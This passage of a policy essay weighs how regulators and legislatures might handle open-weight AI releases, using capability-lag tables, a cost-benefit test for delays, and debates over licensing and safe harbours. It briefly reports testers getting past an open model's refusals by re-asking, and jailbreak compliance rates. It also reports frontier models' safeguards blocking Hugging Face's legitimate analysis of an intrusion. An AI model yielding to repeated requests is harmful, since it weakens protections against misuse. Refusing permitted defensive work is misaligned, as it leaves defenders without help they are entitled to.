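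Those who argue that weights are protected speech note that a laboratory may publish them so that others can check its results, much as Bernstein wanted to share Snuffle with other cryptographers. The court in *Corley* also rejected the idea that code loses protection merely because it instructs a machine. Because a language model's function is to produce text, critics say that its functional and expressive parts can't be separated. Nobel and colleagues cite scholars on both sides, including Michael Paradis, who thinks that most regulation of large language models must meet the strictest constitutional test.

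Mark and Scher have the better argument about weights in general, because most people download them to run a model, not to learn what the developer thinks. But the comparison with object code may not decide a case. Even if weights are speech, *Corley* suggests that a court could uphold a narrow restriction based on a model's ability to break into hospital computer systems. A court would probably strike down a ban on models that give unwelcome political answers, even if it considered weights only instructions to a machine, because the ban would target expression itself.

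## What should regulators do where the statute is silent?

General law mostly deals with harmful releases after they happen. If an AI statute does not mention open-weight release, a regulator that wants to prevent the next harmful one can leave developers alone or use whatever other powers it has. American companies and officials argued over that choice in the summer of 2026.

### The case for leaving open weights alone

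In July, some officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), it had 235 signatories by 2 August. They included Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

The signatories argue that open weights let a university or a start-up build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices. They say customers also keep control of their data and do not depend on one provider. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace, but reply that defenders need comparable models because attackers already use advanced AI. They also argue that relying on a few closed models would create single points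 of failure, with faults that outsiders cannot detect. They want governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

The attack on Hugging Face supports their point about defence. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* recounts that the company asked frontier models for help analysing the intrusion, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own servers.

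A national restriction may also achieve little. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5 per cent, according to figures the Manhattan Institute cites. If an American regulator delays an American release, a developer can download a Chinese model the same day. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them.

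Officials also object that rules go out of date at once. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a conference in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after completing its process, The Straits Times reported. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a more careful version of this argument. Around the time of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computation after the user asked a question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but was almost certainly below the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

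A training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP can miss a model that is more capable than one it covers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, used an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released eleven months later, scores 148 but used about one-sixth as much compute, which puts it below the threshold.

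New training methods can make technical numbers obsolete, which is a good argument against fixing them in a statute. The argument is much weaker against a duty to report stolen weights or to tell a regulator about a planned release, because a new training method does not make either duty obsolete.

### The case for acting before release

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. He opposes a ban, partly because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He wants mandatory testing before release of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Alignment risks arise when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

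Amodei agrees with the signatories about competition and access, but does not agree that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He does not claim to know this will happen, but he thinks testing should settle the question before release, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

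The argument from irreversibility is that a regulator who wrongly delays a safe model can soon lift the delay, but one who wrongly lets a company publish a dangerous model cannot undo the release. The signatories' standard of demonstrated harm is therefore risky for open weights, because regulators would act only after somebody had been harmed, and could not then control the copies already made. *Beyond the Binary* makes the same objection to waiting for clear evidence. Delay can also do permanent damage, for example if a start-up runs out of money or a hospital lacks a defensive tool when it needs one, but this damage is usually smaller than the disasters Amodei describes.

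The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the same dispute about defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who could use GLM-5.2 during an attack and most hospitals do not.

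Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the letter's signatories sell the chips, cloud services and software that people use to run open ones. But Z.ai publishes weights and still co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, which recommends suspending a release if the model crosses a "red line" for an unacceptable outcome in areas such as cyberattacks or biological threats.

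Testing in one country would not cover models from other countries. Amodei accepts that effective testing would need to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit from it too.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models affects both arguments. If open models are years behind, a regulator has time to watch what closed models can do before anyone can download the same abilities. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, including its collection *Open-weight models*, and from Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

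| Source and date | What the tests measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber capability | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's July estimate is based on two kinds of test. In one, models attempted 70 tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the other, models attempted a complete attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI treats this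 result as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests of this kind.

AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their two cyber estimates from 2026 do not show that the lag grew again after July. AISI had warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. In other tests, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, judged the open model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about that model.

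Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares them with private tests and suggests that public benchmarks understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. Private tests have their own bias, since researchers often run open models through outside hosts that may serve them in a degraded form.

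By any of these figures, the lag is measured in months, and few governments can pass a statute that quickly. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model in January, AISI's range implies that a downloadable model would have it between May and August.

### What a release adds to the risk

To judge how much harm a release would do, a regulator needs to know its added risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with other tools. The lag does not show this. Tse and colleagues point out that a model adds very little risk if it can only do what older open models already can.

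The clearest recent evidence concerns software updates. Developers often publish a security fix in their source code before users receive the update, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. This was research, not a real attack. A closed model might manage the same, but its seller can block such requests or ban the customer.

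AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again. V4-Pro was also cheap to run. On tasks that it and the closed Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

Some of this reflects how particular companies build their models. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests that used common tricks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The evaluation also found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. So an open model can have good safeguards at release, but the evaluation does not show that they would survive if someone retrained the weights.

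### A test for delaying a release

Suppose a regulator can hold back a release for some months while experts test the model. The review is worth its cost if:

q × p × L > B × t

p is the probability that the release causes a serious harm that would not otherwise happen, L is the loss from that harm, and q is the chance that the review prevents that harm. B is the benefit the public loses in each month of waiting, and t is the number of months. The left side is the expected loss that the review prevents, and the right side is the total benefit the public loses by waiting.

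Take q = 0.5, p = 0.01, L = $10 billion and B = $20 million. These figures are invented. The expected saving is:

0.5 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $50 million

Each month of delay costs $20 million, and the break-even point is two and a half months. A one-month review therefore passes the test, while a three-month review, which costs $60 million, fails.

The example ignores that a longer review may find more. If three months of testing raised q to 0.7, the expected saving would be $70 million and the longer review would also pass. But its net gain would be $10 million, less than the one-month review's $30 million. A regulator should therefore compare reviews of different lengths instead of stopping at the first one that passes.

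The same formula shows why irreversibility matters. If the company offered the model only through an API and could prevent four-fifths of the loss by switching it off at the first sign of misuse, a review before release would save only $10 million, and even a one-month delay would cost more than that. If the company offers the API at once and delays only the weights, the public loses less by waiting. If the API provides three-quarters of the benefit, for example, B falls to $5 million, and a three-month review of the weights is worth its $15 million cost. Users who need to run the model on their own machines would bear most of that cost.

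Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in roughly this way. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model first. The company then offered wider access and an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The test leaves out the cost of the testing itself and the possibility that reviewers permanently block a safe model. It assigns a monetary value to deaths and does not account for whether the people who would be harmed are the ones who benefit. It also considers each release separately. If 20 releases each carry an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent.

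The main difficulty is estimating p. If the true probability is 0.001 rather than 0.01, the expected saving falls to $5 million and a month-long review is not justified. Nobody can estimate p that precisely, so regulators cannot rely on the formula to make the decision. They can still use it to identify which assumption the two sides disagree about and which models deserve attention. When an equally capable model is already available to download, p is close to zero, so a regulator with few staff should concentrate on the first open model to have a dangerous ability.

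### Five ways to respond

Public bodies generally need legal authority for what they do, so the best response on paper may not be available. The table compares five.

| Response | Authority needed | Speed | Can the regulator reverse it? | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the act free | Little for a statement; more for a binding promise | Days | It can withdraw the statement but not the published weights | A dangerous model stays public |
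| Publish provisional guidance | Usually none if it binds nobody | Weeks or months | Yes | Companies do too much or too little until it changes |
| Ask for information | None for a request; a statute for a demand | Days or weeks | Yes, unless secrets leak | Staff time and possible leaks |
| Impose interim controls with an end date | A clear statutory power | Hours or days | Yes, if the weights are still unpublished | Lost benefits for a limited time, and perhaps a lawsuit |
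| Seek legislation | The legislature's own | Months or years | Only by amendment or repeal | A bad rule for a whole industry |

Declaring the act unrestricted can be the least reversible response for open weights, even though it looks cautious because it restrains nobody. A developer that publishes in reliance on the declaration will have a good argument against a later fine, and the regulator cannot get the weights back. The declaration also gives developers less protection than it seems to, since it does not bind courts, other agencies or people with a claim for damages. It suits models well behind the best ones already public, where a mistake would do little harm. A regulator could limit it to such models and exclude any release that adds a dangerous ability.

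For most other models, a request for information is the best first step. It causes no delay if the company answers while preparing its launch, and it improves the regulator's estimate of p. The questions should concern what an attacker could do with the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend that, before release, developers test a version of their model that they have retrained for harmful purposes, because a test with the safeguards intact shows only the minimum the model can do. A regulator can ask whether the company has run that test and what it found.

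Provisional guidance is useful when many companies have the same question. It is safer with an expiry date, because outdated summaries can stay in circulation, as those of the AI Office's April 2025 figures did. The regulator should also identify the arguments it has not yet considered and promise not to punish companies for following the guidance before it changes. Without that promise, a careful company has to treat provisional guidance as final.

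Interim controls make sense when the weights are still unpublished, the regulator has evidence of a specific dangerous ability, and a statute clearly gives it the power to impose them. The end date matters because it limits the length of the delay, and so the cost. On the invented figures, the 45-day provisional order in the FRONTIER Act would cost $30 million and save $50 million, so it would pass the test. A further 90 days would bring the total cost to $90 million, so to justify them the regulator would need new evidence that the danger was greater than it first thought.

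An interim order should also be narrow and give reasons, unlike the June 2026 order against Anthropic. A company cannot plan for a standard it learns only after a release. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the administration's approach as volatile and says it undercuts global safety and governance.

### What legislation could add

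A legislature can change the law openly, which a regulator interpreting silence cannot. It has several options, and most of them work better together.

The least burdensome option is a duty to give notice of large training runs. Notice delays nothing, so under the formula its burden is little more than paperwork. It gives officials months to prepare before a model exists, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training. But notice alone doesn't stop anything, and regulators who base the duty on compute have to settle awkward questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer that restarts a failed run from an earlier point should count that run twice, and what happens if a model keeps learning after release.

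Review before release lets officials act on the notice. Mark and Scher call it approval regulation and compare it with the certification of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. In the United States it would need a new statute, because under the major questions doctrine a court would be unlikely to find such a power in an existing one. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI, which is the more convincing part of Cairncross's complaint.

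A statute on model weights could deal with slowness by copying merger law. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger notify two federal agencies and usually wait 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more documents, but if they do nothing, the companies may go ahead. To block the deal, the government normally has to go to court. The statute on model weights should also specify whether a developer may release the weights if the regulator has not responded within the 30 days.

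A deadline would also help if American courts treat weights as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system that required cinemas to get state censors' approval for each film. The Court held that a censor must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must prove its case there. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept approval regulation for AI if it has adequate procedural safeguards.

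The statute must also assign the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness and would allow full release only after credible evidence that developers can manage the risks. This could amount to a ban on full release of the most capable models, because current safeguards generally fail once someone retrains the weights, according to Tse and colleagues. If the regulator has to prove danger instead, it will have to allow the release of a model that nobody has tested properly. A fair compromise would require the developer to prove that it ran the worst-case tests and the regulator to prove that the results justify delay.

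### Which companies the duties should cover

Anthropic proposed in June that Congress require independent tests and let the government block or delay dangerous deployments. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 was trained with less than that, so the proposal would not cover some of the open models that Amodei wants tested.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by regulating companies instead of models. A company that spends more than a set amount on AI research would have duties covering everything it does, including internal use and the security of its research secrets. They estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. Spending is easier to audit than compute, and a company cannot escape these duties by training a small model with a new technique. Ball's draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence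 Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), sets the amount at $1 billion over 36 months for its duty to publish a safety framework.

This approach could miss a company that distils a larger model, which may spend far less than $1 billion and still be the first to publish a dangerous ability. Open-weight release makes this more serious, because one small company can give the ability to everyone. A legislature could use spending to decide which companies have standing duties. It could also let the regulator designate an individual model below the spending threshold when tests show that it is dangerous, much as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

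### A safe harbour for open weights

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability or penalties if it meets set conditions. For open-weight release, it would replace a weak permission, meaning that no rule forbids the release, with a strong one, meaning that a rule expressly allows it.

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI laboratories antitrust protection if they publish capable open-weight models. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and the leading laboratories want Congress to let them work together against security threats, including the distillation of their models. Laboratories that accept the protection would have to release models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The companies could share information about attacks, and the public would get American models to build on.

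A schedule puts pressure on the evaluators, because a failed test would disrupt a release that customers are expecting. The proposal therefore depends on a laboratory whose model fails being able to miss a date without losing its protection. It also depends on models being good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that rivals can copy the company's best work. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the range of models meeting these conditions is narrow.

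Under Ball's draft statute, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from AI should consider how the company distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. An open-weight developer usually has neither over a downloaded copy. But under the draft these facts create no defence and no presumption either way, so they do not give a developer a safe harbour to rely on before publishing.

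A more direct safe harbour could protect a developer from regulatory penalties if it ran the worst-case tests, gave notice and waited out the review period. It should not limit injured people's claims for damages, because they never agreed to the arrangement and the prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to take the tests seriously. The protection should end if the developer hid a bad result.

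### When a request becomes a licence

Critics say the American government created a licensing system in 2026 without a statute. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the June order against Anthropic and, two weeks later, OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. It also cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. It objects that officials have kept the testing framework secret.

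The executive order that set up the voluntary reviews seems to rule this out, stating that "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the release of new models. The Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction between that clause and the export restriction. The two may be legally consistent, because the clause limits only how one section of the order is read, and Commerce relied on an older statute. That makes the criticism more serious, since a promise not to require licences under one power does little to limit officials if they can get the same result under another.

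The government can reply that OpenAI agreed, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its product overnight. The Center for American Progress also warns that under such a system, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back one company's release while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The Center does not allege that either has happened.

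In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that informal government pressure on book distributors was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of those it considered unsuitable for the young, thanked them for their cooperation and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. The Court reasoned that distributors understood these notices as threats. A developer could use this case only if a court treated its model as speech. Mark and Scher doubt that a court would treat weights as speech, though they think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with language models.

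The objection applies to several of the responses above. Companies may follow provisional guidance as if it were law, and a request for information may feel like an order. A regulator can reduce this pressure by publishing its requests once they no longer need to be secret, stating in writing that a refusal has no consequences, and keeping the officials who make the requests out of decisions on contracts and export licences. If officials would not accept a refusal because they think the model is too dangerous, they should use a power that a court can review.

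The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it suggests that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily. Any restriction, including one on open weights, would come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. This answers the objection better than a promise to leave companies alone, which officials would probably break in an emergency.

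Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a different remedy, an independent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, according to The Straits Times. That private organisation supervises American stockbrokers under a federal agency's oversight. An AI version could hire experts and update its rules faster than a government department. But Bessent would give companies a significant say over safety reviews, and the largest American developers mostly sell closed models. They would help decide whether a competitor may give away a similar model, so the body would need a rule keeping them out of those decisions.
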